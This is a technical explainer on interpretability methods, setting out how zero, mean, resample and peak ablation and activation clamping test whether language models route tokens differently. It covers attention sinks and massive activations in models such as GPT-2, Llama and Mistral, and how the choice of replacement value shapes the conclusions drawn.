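# Ablation and activation clamping as tests of whether a language model routes tokens differently

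## What would show that a language model routes tokens differently?

Ablation and activation clamping both change a neural network's internal values while it runs. In ablation, a researcher replaces the output of one part of the network with a stand-in value, such as zero or an average, and measures how the network's predictions change. In clamping, the researcher holds that output at a value chosen for its expected effect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, can use both methods to test for token-specific routing, in which a language model sends different tokens through different computations rather than applying the same computation to all of them.

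Showing that a language model routes tokens differently requires intervening on its activations, not just observing them. For example, if a neuron activates on commas but not on nouns, we can test whether it acts as a gate for commas by clamping its activation to zero and seeing what changes.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019 that is still a standard test subject), and each layer then adds something to that vector. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

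$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its share. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one component's contribution, put another in its place, and let the remaining layers run on the altered total. A component can be anything that allows such a swap: an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or one channel (one coordinate) of a vector.

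Attention heads carry information between positions. For each token, a head scores that token and all earlier ones for relevance, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the tokens' "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. The weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so many heads put the excess weight on the first token. That token carries little information and has an unusually small value vector, so the head adds almost nothing. A token that collects excess attention in this way is called an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls a head dormant when it behaves like this, and active when it attends to relevant context and adds substantially to the stream. Active and dormant are examples of processing modes, the distinct states that a component or layer may take.

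An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called a "feed-forward layer") works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each number after the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron, and GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, weighted by the activations, plus a constant vector. Forcing a neuron's activation from 0 to 3 therefore adds three times its output vector to the stream at that position.

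Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales the stream by layer normalization. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the variant in the Llama models, which divides a vector of width $d$ by its length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Deleting one large entry of the vector makes every other entry bigger after normalization, because the next block receives only the vector's proportions. The extreme case is the massive activation, a value hundreds or thousands of times the typical one, which appears on a few tokens in fixed channels. Sun and colleagues found that normalization turns such tokens into nearly the same vector regardless of the text, and the same tokens often serve as attention sinks.

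### Measuring an effect

The usual measure of damage is cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, averaged over a text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) reports a perplexity of 32.3 for GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles, which corresponds to a loss of about 3.48. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

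Comparisons between token classes need care because the classes have different baseline perplexities. When Balogh sorted tokens into eight groups, baseline perplexity ranged from 5.4 in one group to 49.3 in another. A three-point rise would be a 56% increase in the first group but only 6% in the second. Comparing changes in loss, or percentage changes in perplexity, avoids this problem.

Loss and perplexity register only the probability of the correct token. If an intervention moves probability from one wrong token to another, neither of them changes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution $P$ over next tokens before the intervention with the distribution $Q$ after it:

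$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this sensitivity means it also picks up variation unrelated to the question being tested.

### Four claims of rising strength

"This component routes commas" can mean at least four things.

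1. Difference: the component's activation differs between commas and other tokens.
2. Importance: changing the component affects the output more on commas than elsewhere.
3. Need: without the component, the model cannot do its job on commas.
4. Switching: the component moves commas from one processing mode into another.

Recorded activations are enough to support a claim that a component responds differently to two kinds of token, and overlapping distributions on fresh text would refute it. The claim is worth little by itself, because nearly every component responds differently to commas and nouns.

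Showing that a component is important requires an intervention, so the researcher ablates it and compares the rise in loss on the two classes. A larger rise on commas supports the claim, provided it exceeds the rise from ablating randomly chosen components of the same size, a control that Barez and colleagues recommend. They also define a specificity score, which divides the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Equal effects on both classes refute the claim, and so does a gap that also appears when random components are ablated.

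A component can matter far more for one class of tokens than for others and still be dispensable for that class. If ablating a head raises loss by 0.02 on program code and by 0.001 on prose, the head is twenty times as important for code, yet the model predicts code almost as well without it. To show that the model needs a component for a class, the drop in performance on that class must be large in absolute terms. Barez and colleagues score need as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives 0.75. If performance on the class barely changes, the model doesn't need the component, at least when the rest of the model can compensate. A large drop is evidence of need, provided that it came from removing the component and not from the value that replaced it.

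Guo and colleagues describe a head in Llama 2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, that is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero makes predictions markedly worse on code but barely affects them on Wikipedia. This is solid evidence that the head matters more for code than for Wikipedia text. How far it shows that the model needs the head for code depends on how much of the model's skill at code is lost without it, and on whether zero was a fair replacement for the head's usual output.

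Testing for switching differs from testing the other claims because the researcher has to measure the state of other components. A model can need a neuron on commas because the neuron supplies part of the answer, even if it doesn't change how any other component behaves. To show switching, a researcher has to force the component's value and check whether the rest of the layer, or the heads after it, switch to the other mode. For active and dormant heads, the natural measure is the share of attention on the first token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a candidate switch in a small Llama model, a single channel whose value controls how much attention the first token receives.

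If forcing a component's value doesn't change the mode, the component only indicates the mode and doesn't control it. Similarly, an oven's light is on whenever the oven is hot, but unscrewing the bulb doesn't cool the oven. Balogh describes a neuron in GPT-2 as "diagnostic, not causal" in this sense.

### Turning a mode off and turning it on

The claim that a component switches tokens into a mode of processing combines two separate claims, that the component is necessary for the mode and that it is sufficient. It is necessary if turning it off stops tokens that normally use the mode from using it. It is sufficient if turning it on makes tokens that normally don't use the mode use it. Forcing the component on and off for each kind of token gives four experiments.

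| | Force the component "off" | Force the component "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that normally use the mode | Test of necessity: the mode stops if the component is necessary | Control: little should change |
| Tokens that normally do not use it | Control: little should change | Test of sufficiency: the mode starts if the component is sufficient |

Controls that force a component into the state it is already in are worth including. Clamping a component "on" for tokens where it is already on should barely change the model's predictions. If it makes them much worse, the clamped value is a poor substitute for the natural one, and damage from the same value on other tokens is weak evidence that the model routes those tokens differently.

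A component can pass the ablation test and fail the clamping test, or the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with two toy circuits, which carry over directly to modes. If a mode starts only when components A and B are both on, turning off either one stops it, but turning on A alone does not start it, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If either A or B is enough to start the mode, turning on A starts it, but turning off A on a token where B is also on changes nothing, so A is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who ran only ablations would find both components of the first circuit and miss both components of the second.

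The word "sufficient" has a stricter meaning in work on circuits, the sets of components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues define it by a test that replaces everything outside the circuit with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Hardly any single neuron could pass this test. The test for a switch leaves the rest of the network working and checks only whether the one component starts the mode.

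In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) raise the harder objection that an average effect over many prompts does not establish that a component was necessary on any particular prompt. The objection is fair, but it is less serious for language models than for medicine. A researcher can run the same text with and without the change and compare the results token by token, while nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher still needs to state what stays fixed in the second run, especially whether later components may respond to the change.

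A successful "on" experiment shows that activating a channel strongly enough is sufficient to start a mode, but the model may ordinarily start that mode by other means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes the general point that an intervention can work without following the path that the untouched model takes. The claim that the model itself uses the channel therefore depends on the test of necessity.

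### Why two peaks in a histogram are not enough

Observation alone cannot fill any of the four cells. The observation most easily mistaken for evidence of different routing is a bimodal activation, whose values cluster around two levels with few in between, like a switch, but it can have simpler causes. The inputs may already form two clusters, for example because each token either is or isn't a comma, and a purely linear component will often turn two clusters of vectors into two clusters of numbers. The nonlinear function can also produce a peak. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, returns almost zero for strongly negative inputs, so any neuron that is mostly off will have many values near zero. Even when a neuron has two clearly separate states, its output vector may have no effect on anything downstream.

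A neuron's correlation with the mode is little better as evidence that the neuron controls it, because both can have the same cause. Suppose an early layer writes a signal marking the first token into the residual stream, and both a neuron and a group of later heads respond to that signal. The neuron will predict the heads' mode perfectly, but forcing it off will leave the heads unchanged. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than their methods supported.

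An intervention does not by itself justify a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers that relied on measurements such as ablation effects. None had a section on the assumptions under which its measurements would justify such a conclusion.

### Routers in plain view, and routing by inference

Mixture-of-experts models are built to route tokens, so researchers don't have to infer that routing exists. These models replace a single MLP with many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, weighted by the router. Researchers can read the router's choices directly, and overriding them necessarily sends the token to different experts.

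A list of the router's choices does not show how much each expert matters, whether the model needs it, or why the router chose it. The first two have to be measured. As *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) points out, counting how often the router selects an expert ignores the weight on that expert's output, and an expert with a tiny weight may contribute next to nothing. On the reason for the choices, *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes a split in the literature. In some work, experts specialize in broad domains such as biology, while in other work they respond to particular tokens or to syntax. *RouterInterp* (2026) tried to explain the router's choices in words for two open models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE-1B-7B. Its explanations scored 0.49 and 0.60, against 0.30 and 0.34 for explanations from single tokens alone, so token identity seems to explain part of the routing but not nearly all of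 it. Its results also suggest that one expert typically covers several unrelated domains.

An ordinary dense model has no router, so every token passes through every weight of every layer. All 3,072 neurons of a GPT-2 Small layer compute a value whether or not it makes any difference. Balogh argues that something like routing still happens inside a single MLP, through the pattern of neurons that are on and off. On this account, the MLP processes some tokens almost linearly and applies a substantial nonlinear correction to others.

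The claim that a dense model routes tokens can be true by definition. Balogh cites a 2018 proof by Balestriero and Baraniuk that networks with piecewise-linear neurons divide their input space into regions and apply a different linear map (plus a constant) in each. In that sense, every such network routes every input. The claim is informative only if the model has a small number of modes, recognizable across many tokens, and something identifiable determines which mode a token gets.

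### Discrete pathways or distributed specialization

Opinions differ on what routing would look like inside a language model. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) sets out two opposing hypotheses about neurons with unusual influence on rare tokens, and both apply more widely. On the modular hypothesis, a dense model has developed something like a mixture of experts on its own. The specialized neurons form clusters, receive input from particular attention heads, and switch on and off in discrete patterns. On the distributed hypothesis, the specialized neurons act together but are scattered through the layer, any token can reach them through the usual attention heads, and their involvement varies by degree and with context.

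A cluster is a group of neurons whose activations depend more on one another than on the activations of neurons outside the group. A neuron's position in an MLP layer has no meaning, since reordering the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the layer's function.

Some of a hypothesis's predictions can be true while others are false. A mode could be all-or-nothing even if the neurons that produce it are spread across the whole layer, so finding them scattered would not be evidence against discrete switching. Interventions distinguish the possibilities better than maps of which neurons fire together. If a discrete pathway depends on one component, clamping that component to increasingly extreme values should have little effect up to some threshold and then switch the mode. If specialization is distributed, the response should be gradual, and no single component should have much effect.

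That last prediction makes null results hard to interpret. If ablating one neuron changes nothing, the model may have no routing, or many neurons may share the routing. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, favours the distributed hypothesis, but describes the findings as correlational and acknowledges that ablation may miss distributed redundancy.

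## What does each intervention put in place of the original activation?

Later layers always need a number as input. As Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to write something in its place.

Let $x$ be a token together with the text before it, and let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on that token. The usual interventions differ only in the value that replaces $a(x)$.

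| Intervention | Replace $a(x)$ by |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ |
| Mean ablation | $\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a(x_j)$, the average over $N$ reference tokens |
| Class-conditional mean | $\bar a_C$, the same average over reference tokens of class $C$ only |
| Resample ablation | $a(x')$, where $x'$ is another input, the donor |
| Peak ablation | $y_k + \varepsilon/2$, the midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of activations |
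| Clamping | $c$, a value the researcher chooses |

If the component is a whole attention head or MLP layer, $a(x)$ is a vector. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation averages each channel separately, which can produce a combination of values that no token has. Copying the whole vector from a single donor avoids this because all the channels come from the same token.

The choice of donor changes what the intervention tests. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the replacement value is independent of the current input. Zero, the mean and the activation from a randomly drawn donor all qualify, but the activation from a matched donor does not. If the donor is the same sentence with one name changed, its activation still carries the information the two sentences share, so the intervention removes only the effect of the name.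 Li and Janson call this counterfactual ablation. They propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

Peak ablation replaces an activation with its most common value. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed it in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, on the hypothesis that a neuron has a default value when the text contains nothing relevant to it, and that departures from the default carry the information. They sorted each neuron's recorded activations into bins of equal width and used the midpoint of the fullest bin as the default. They then replaced randomly chosen channels inside the attention heads of several models. With half the channels replaced in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation. The three results are close because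 most of these channels have a single peak near zero, so the three constants are nearly equal. Resampling, which substitutes activations from other text, lowered accuracy much further, to between 18% and 27%, when that text was random characters, random tokens or machine-written. This is probably because a resampled activation carries specific information about the wrong text, while a constant carries none.

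### Zero and mean ablation are clamps

Zero ablation is a clamp at $c = 0$, and mean ablation is a clamp at $c = \bar a$. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined ablating a unit in an image classifier as clamping its activity to a fixed value. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, write both ablations in the notation of causal inference, as $\mathrm{do}(S \leftarrow 0)$ and $\mathrm{do}(S \leftarrow \bar a_S)$, where $S$ is the set of components they hold fixed.

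Clamping the activation of a neuron in an MLP layer to $c$ has the same effect as deleting the neuron and adding $c\,v$ to the layer's constant vector, where $v$ is the neuron's output vector. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, note the same equivalence for simple feed-forward networks. Clamping the neuron on all tokens therefore stops it from distinguishing between them, and the choice of $c$ determines which state they all share.

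Another way to compare the two ablations is to split the activation into its reference mean and the variation around that mean:

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this split for attention heads. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation keeps $\mu$ and removes $\delta(x)$. Resampling also keeps $\mu$ but replaces $\delta(x)$ with the donor's variation, $\delta(x')$.

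The part of an activation that stays constant across texts can be something the model needs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler, so its algorithm is fully known. At each position the model outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the tokens' positions, which are the same in every text. Resampling that connection from another text therefore changes nothing the model uses, but zeroing it removes the positions. Before choosing a replacement, the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions counts as part of the task, and so whether the connection belongs to the mechanism.

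Neither zero nor the mean is reliably the less damaging replacement. Morcos and colleagues found the mean more damaging than zero in image classifiers. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general, and found that the result depended on the activation function, the training method and the order in which they ablated neurons. Zero did less damage in networks that they had trained with ReLU neurons and dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Dropout had already exposed those networks to many artificial zeros, which may explain the difference.

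In a test of routing, the value a clamp sets matters more than how much damage it does. Clamping to a value that one class of tokens normally has puts every token into that class's state, while clamping to a value that no token has puts them all into a state the model may never use.

### One component, two codings

Suppose a text contains 90 ordinary tokens and 10 special ones. A component has activation 0 on the ordinary tokens and 10 on the special tokens, and the next step in the model computes

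$$f(a) = \max(0,\ a - 5)$$

Without any intervention, the next step outputs 0 on ordinary tokens and 5 on special tokens. This is the special-high coding. The mean activation is $(90 \times 0 + 10 \times 10)/100 = 1$, and the most common value is 0. A donor drawn at random from the 100 tokens is special with probability 0.1, so the expected output under resampling is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ for every token that receives a donor's value.

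| Special-high coding | Value written | Output on ordinary tokens (normally 0) | Output on special tokens (normally 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Peak ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random resampling | 0 or 10 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Zero ablation works as expected here. It takes the special tokens out of their mode and leaves the ordinary tokens unchanged, so it tests necessity. Clamping at 10 puts ordinary tokens into the special mode, so it tests sufficiency. Mean ablation gives the same outputs as zero ablation, but only because the mean activation, 1, is below the threshold of 5.

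If we reverse the coding, so that ordinary tokens have activation 10 and special tokens have 0, the component separates the two classes just as well and the next step is unchanged. But the mean is now 9 and the most common value is 10.

| Special-low coding | Value written | Output on ordinary tokens (normally 5) | Output on special tokens (normally 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
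| Mean ablation | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Peak ablation | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Random resampling | 0 or 10 | 4.5 on average | 4.5 on average |
| Clamp at 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Zero ablation now pushes all 90 ordinary tokens into the special mode and leaves the special tokens unchanged, so it has become the test of sufficiency and the clamp at 10 the test of necessity. The component still plays a part in processing the special tokens. Zeroing it has no effect on them because it was already at zero there.

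The average damage is also misleading. Zero ablation changes the output by an average of 0.5 per token in the special-high coding and 4.5 in the special-low coding. The second figure is nine times the first because ordinary tokens are nine times as common as special ones, not because the component has a larger role.

Under both codings, mean ablation changes the output for a special token more than for an ordinary token. In the special-low coding, it moves the output for special tokens from 0 to 4 and for ordinary tokens from 5 to 4. But ordinary tokens account for 90 of the 130 units of total change across the text, so a single average over all tokens would make it seem that most of the damage was to ordinary tokens.

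No token in either coding has the mean activation. This can happen with any two-peaked distribution, because the mean often falls between the peaks. Substituting the mean can also change a token's output even when the mean is close to one of the peaks. If the threshold in the special-low coding were 9.5 instead of 5, replacing an ordinary token's activation with the mean of 9 would change the activation by only a tenth but still switch the output to 0, the value for special tokens.

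The threshold also makes mean ablation and resampling give different results. In a forum discussion headed *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation*, one commenter describes mean ablation as an approximation to resampling. The approximation is exact if everything after the component is linear, because the output for the average activation then equals the average of the outputs. It fails in the special-high coding, where mean ablation produces an output of 0 on every token, while resampling produces 5 on one token in ten.

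Under both codings, resampling gives a special token a 90% chance of receiving an ordinary token's value and an ordinary token a 10% chance of receiving a special token's value. These probabilities depend on which tokens serve as donors, not on the numbers the component uses. In this example, peak ablation writes the ordinary tokens' value under both codings, so it always tests whether the special tokens need their own value. But with a different component, if the rare class had nearly identical activations and the common class had widely spread ones, the rare class could fill the tallest bin, and peak ablation would give the common tokens the rare class's value.

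### Two-level activations in trained models

The gating channel described in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* comes close to the special-high coding. In one five-token input to Llama-3.2-1B, the channel's value was 8.8 on the first token and 0.8, −0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 on the other four. Zero is within the range of the later tokens' values, so zeroing the channel should give the first token a roughly ordinary value. This may not hold for other models. Massive activations appear when the gating channel is very high in some of the six models studied and when it is very low in others, so the right direction for a clamp depends on the model.

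This channel's mean depends heavily on the length of the text. Over the five tokens it is about 2.0, which is twice the highest value on any later token and less than a quarter of the value on the first. If the later tokens kept the same average in a text of 1,000 tokens, the mean would be about 0.36, which is an ordinary value for a later token. Mean ablation would therefore insert a value that none of the tokens has on short prompts, but would act much like zero ablation on long documents.

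The channel is also a simple place to see what clamping a single coordinate involves. If $h$ is the vector that enters the MLP layer and $\bar h$ is the same vector with channel $i$ set to zero, the clamped vector is

$$\bar h + c\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in channel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. The channel sits after layer normalization, so overwriting it does not rescale the layer's other inputs, as the same change before normalization would.

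The activations of other components peak away from zero. Pochinkov and colleagues show a channel with two nonzero peaks in RoBERTa, an older model that fills in masked words. Zero ablation would set this channel to zero for every token, which matches neither peak, while peak ablation would set it to the value at the taller peak.

A channel's activations can also cluster around more than two levels. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded hidden-state channels in a Llama model as it read news items about world affairs, sport, business and technology. On the channels that responded most strongly, each topic produced a roughly bell-shaped cluster of activations around its own mean, with limited overlap between clusters. The clusters overlapped much more on weakly responding channels. The mean across several such clusters can fall between two clusters or inside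 one, so mean ablation on a business story might insert a value typical of sport.

Haider and colleagues therefore make the intervention depend on the activation itself. For a concept $C$ with mean $\mu_C$ and standard deviation $\sigma_C$, they intervene only if

$$\mu_C - \tau\sigma_C \le a(x) \le \mu_C + \tau\sigma_C$$

where $\tau$ sets the width of the range, and otherwise leave the activation alone. Compared with masking the whole neuron, this reduced the damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points. That is good evidence that the ranges matter to later layers, though the concepts were labels for whole texts and not for single tokens.

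### How much the choice matters in practice

The replacement value does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani ablated sets of components in five models on six tasks, first with zeros and then with means. When the sets consisted of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97. For sets of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. The largest differences were in two Llama models. Using means instead of zeros lowered a score for how necessary the neurons were from 0.48 to 0.39 in one model and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

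This agreement is reassuring for claims about large sets of components, but it is weak evidence for a claim about one neuron with two states. The neuron sets were large (about 2,200 neurons on average in one model), and the peculiarities of single neurons can average out in a set that size.

Oskin's results show that replacement methods can agree in one experiment and disagree in another on the same components. He identified the components that mattered most for individual predictions in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. Replacing those components with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. When he instead kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin attributes the better result for zeros to the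 fact that most of what the model writes at a position works against the predicted token. Zeroing the rest of the model removes that opposition, which makes the components he kept look more capable of producing the prediction than they are.

### What a researcher has to report

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that no two had used the same ablation procedure. They also retested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The original study had replaced every activation outside the circuit with a mean, and the circuit retained 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Other reasonable procedures gave figures above 100% or below zero. A result is hard to interpret or repeat without five pieces of information.

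1. The component, and where the replacement takes effect. A researcher can change a head's output for every later component, or only for one of them. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they replaced individual connections instead of whole outputs. For a single channel, it also matters whether the change comes before or after normalization.
2. The token positions changed. If a clamp applies to the whole text, an ordinary token's prediction may get worse only because attention has carried information from an altered special token earlier in the text. Clamping one token at a time separates the two effects.
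3. The reference distribution behind any average: which texts, which tokens and how many. Li and Subramani computed a separate mean for each position in the prompt. The first token then gets its own mean, which preserves much of what distinguishes it from later tokens, while a mean pooled over all positions does not. The number of texts matters as well, since the score for the name circuit rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more prompts.
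4. The donor for any resampled value: how the researcher chose it, whether it matches the original in position or wording, and whether several components take their values from the same donor.
5. The outcome measured, the tokens it covers and the way of averaging. For the name circuit, taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than averaging first and then taking the percentage.

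*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. It tests how well different rankings pick out backup heads, which take over part of a task when other heads fail, in GPT-2 Small. It replaces activations with zeros, with means over all token positions in 96 prompts, or with resampled values, each a single activation drawn uniformly from the same prompts and positions. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them one at a time scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampled values and 0.75 with means, averaged over four sets of prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The resampling result may be complicated by the inclusion of first tokens, because a token in the middle of a sentence will sometimes receive an activation that a head produced on an attention sink.

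## When does zero ablation measure damage instead of necessity?

Zero ablation measures damage when zeroing a component puts the model into a state that it never reaches on ordinary text. Later layers then receive an input that training did not prepare them for, and loss rises for that reason, whether or not the model needed what the component usually supplies. Li and Subramani note that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. *Thinking Sparks!*, which zeroes attention heads, therefore treats a large effect only as evidence of need under complete removal, not as an estimate of what the heads normally do.

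The most dramatic cases involve massive activations, because of what normalization does to the rest of the vector once the large value is gone.

### How one zero changes the rest of the vector

Suppose a token's vector in the residual stream has only four channels and equals (100, 1, 1, 1). RMS normalization divides it by its root mean square:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{100^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2}{4}} \approx 50.01$$

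The three small entries come out at about 0.02. The table shows what happens if a researcher overwrites the first channel before normalization.

| Value in the first channel | Root mean square | First entry after normalization | Each other entry after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (original) | 50.01 | 2.00 | 0.020 |
| 98 | 49.01 | 2.00 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 100.00 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
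| 0 | 0.87 | 0 | 1.15 |

Zeroing the first channel makes the other three normalized entries about 58 times larger, while setting it to 98 changes them by 2%. Doubling the channel to 200 moves the raw vector exactly as far as zeroing does but barely changes the normalized vector, so the raw size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Setting the channel to 1, an ordinary value, has nearly the same effect as setting it to 0, because any small value makes the other entries much larger after normalization.

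The exposed entries also become more sensitive to what later layers add. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that the sensitivity of RMS normalization to changes in its input is at most the largest learned scale factor divided by the input's root mean square. With scale factors of 1, that bound rises from 0.02 to 1.15 in the example. The bound also limits the gradient passed back through normalization. While the massive value is present, training can therefore do little to adjust the small entries through this path, which may be why later layers work so poorly when an intervention exposes them.

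Real models come close to the example. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, in seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of vocabulary items develop massive activations when they come first in a text. An early MLP layer typically adds the massive values, and a late layer cancels them with values of the opposite sign. The attention layers in between normally receive a nearly constant vector from the first token. Zeroing the massive values gives these layers a vector they have practically never received from that position.

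### Zeroing massive activations in trained models

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran the original experiment on two 2023 Meta models in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They counted a value as massive if its magnitude was above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA-2 7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 values at a given layer, and at most four of them are massive. The massive values lie in two channels, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break.

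Setting these massive values to zero once, at the layer where they first appear, and letting the rest of the model run normally raised the 7B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity. Its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. In the 13B version, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the values to their means over 100 other texts instead left the 7B model's perplexity at 5.47 and its accuracy at 68.94%.

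Zeroing these values changes them far more than replacing them with their means. The largest value in the 7B model averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Replacing it with its mean therefore changes it by about 6% on a typical text, while zeroing it moves it by 18 standard deviations. In the 13B model, the corresponding figures are about 1% and 87 standard deviations. The experiment did not test changes between these two sizes.

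The control was also weak. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized values did no harm, but those values were only about 0.2, so zeroing them barely changed the model's activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which intervenes on a direction that separates languages, uses a fairer control, random directions scaled to the same length as the intervention being tested. For a massive activation, doubling the value would be another control of equal size, and it should leave the normalized vector nearly unchanged.

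Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on 18 models, one of which had no massive activations. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for five of the models. The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of zeroed to unchanged perplexity.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive values set to zero | Massive values set to their means | Rise in loss from zeroing |
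|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 | 15.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 | 6.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | 0.02 |

Mistral's perplexity after zeroing is itself a sign of malfunction. Its vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, so a model with no information about the text that spread its probability evenly would have a perplexity of about 33,000. The zeroed model's perplexity was nearly 800 times that. It put high probability on wrong tokens, which one would not expect if zeroing had only removed a useful piece of information.

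An unfamiliar state can damage a model's performance without any internal intervention. When Owen and colleagues left out the special token that normally opens every text, Gemma-7B formed no massive activations and its perplexity rose from 6.40 to about 311 million.

### Models that barely suffer

As with Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B, zeroing had little effect on OPT-6.7B, whose perplexity stayed at 10.99, or on GPT-2, whose perplexity moved only from 30.42 to 30.57. The effect can differ greatly between closely related models. Zeroing raised perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing damages, though they noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models whose massive activations rise quickly, stay flat and fall quickly.

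That tendency may be because the researchers zeroed the values at a single layer. Later layers may restore much of what was removed if massive activations build up over several layers, but they don't replace activations that one early layer produces all at once. Falcon-2-11B builds its massive activations in steps, and its perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28. A small rise is therefore weak evidence that a model can do without massive activations, because later layers may have restored them.

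Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, blocked this way of recovering by clamping three massive channels at every layer, either to zero or to the channel's median at that layer. GPT-2's loss then rose from 3.8 to 8.3, while clamping three random channels raised loss by at most 0.18 in any of the models tested. Neither experiment settles the matter for GPT-2. The other experiment may have removed too little, and Li's may have removed too much, because clamping whole channels also removed anything they carried on ordinary tokens.

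### What a harmless mean shows

Owen and colleagues computed separate means for massive activations on starting tokens and on all other tokens, because the two groups differ greatly in scale. They replaced each activation with its group's mean, so a starting token stays in its special mode and loses only the variation within that mode.

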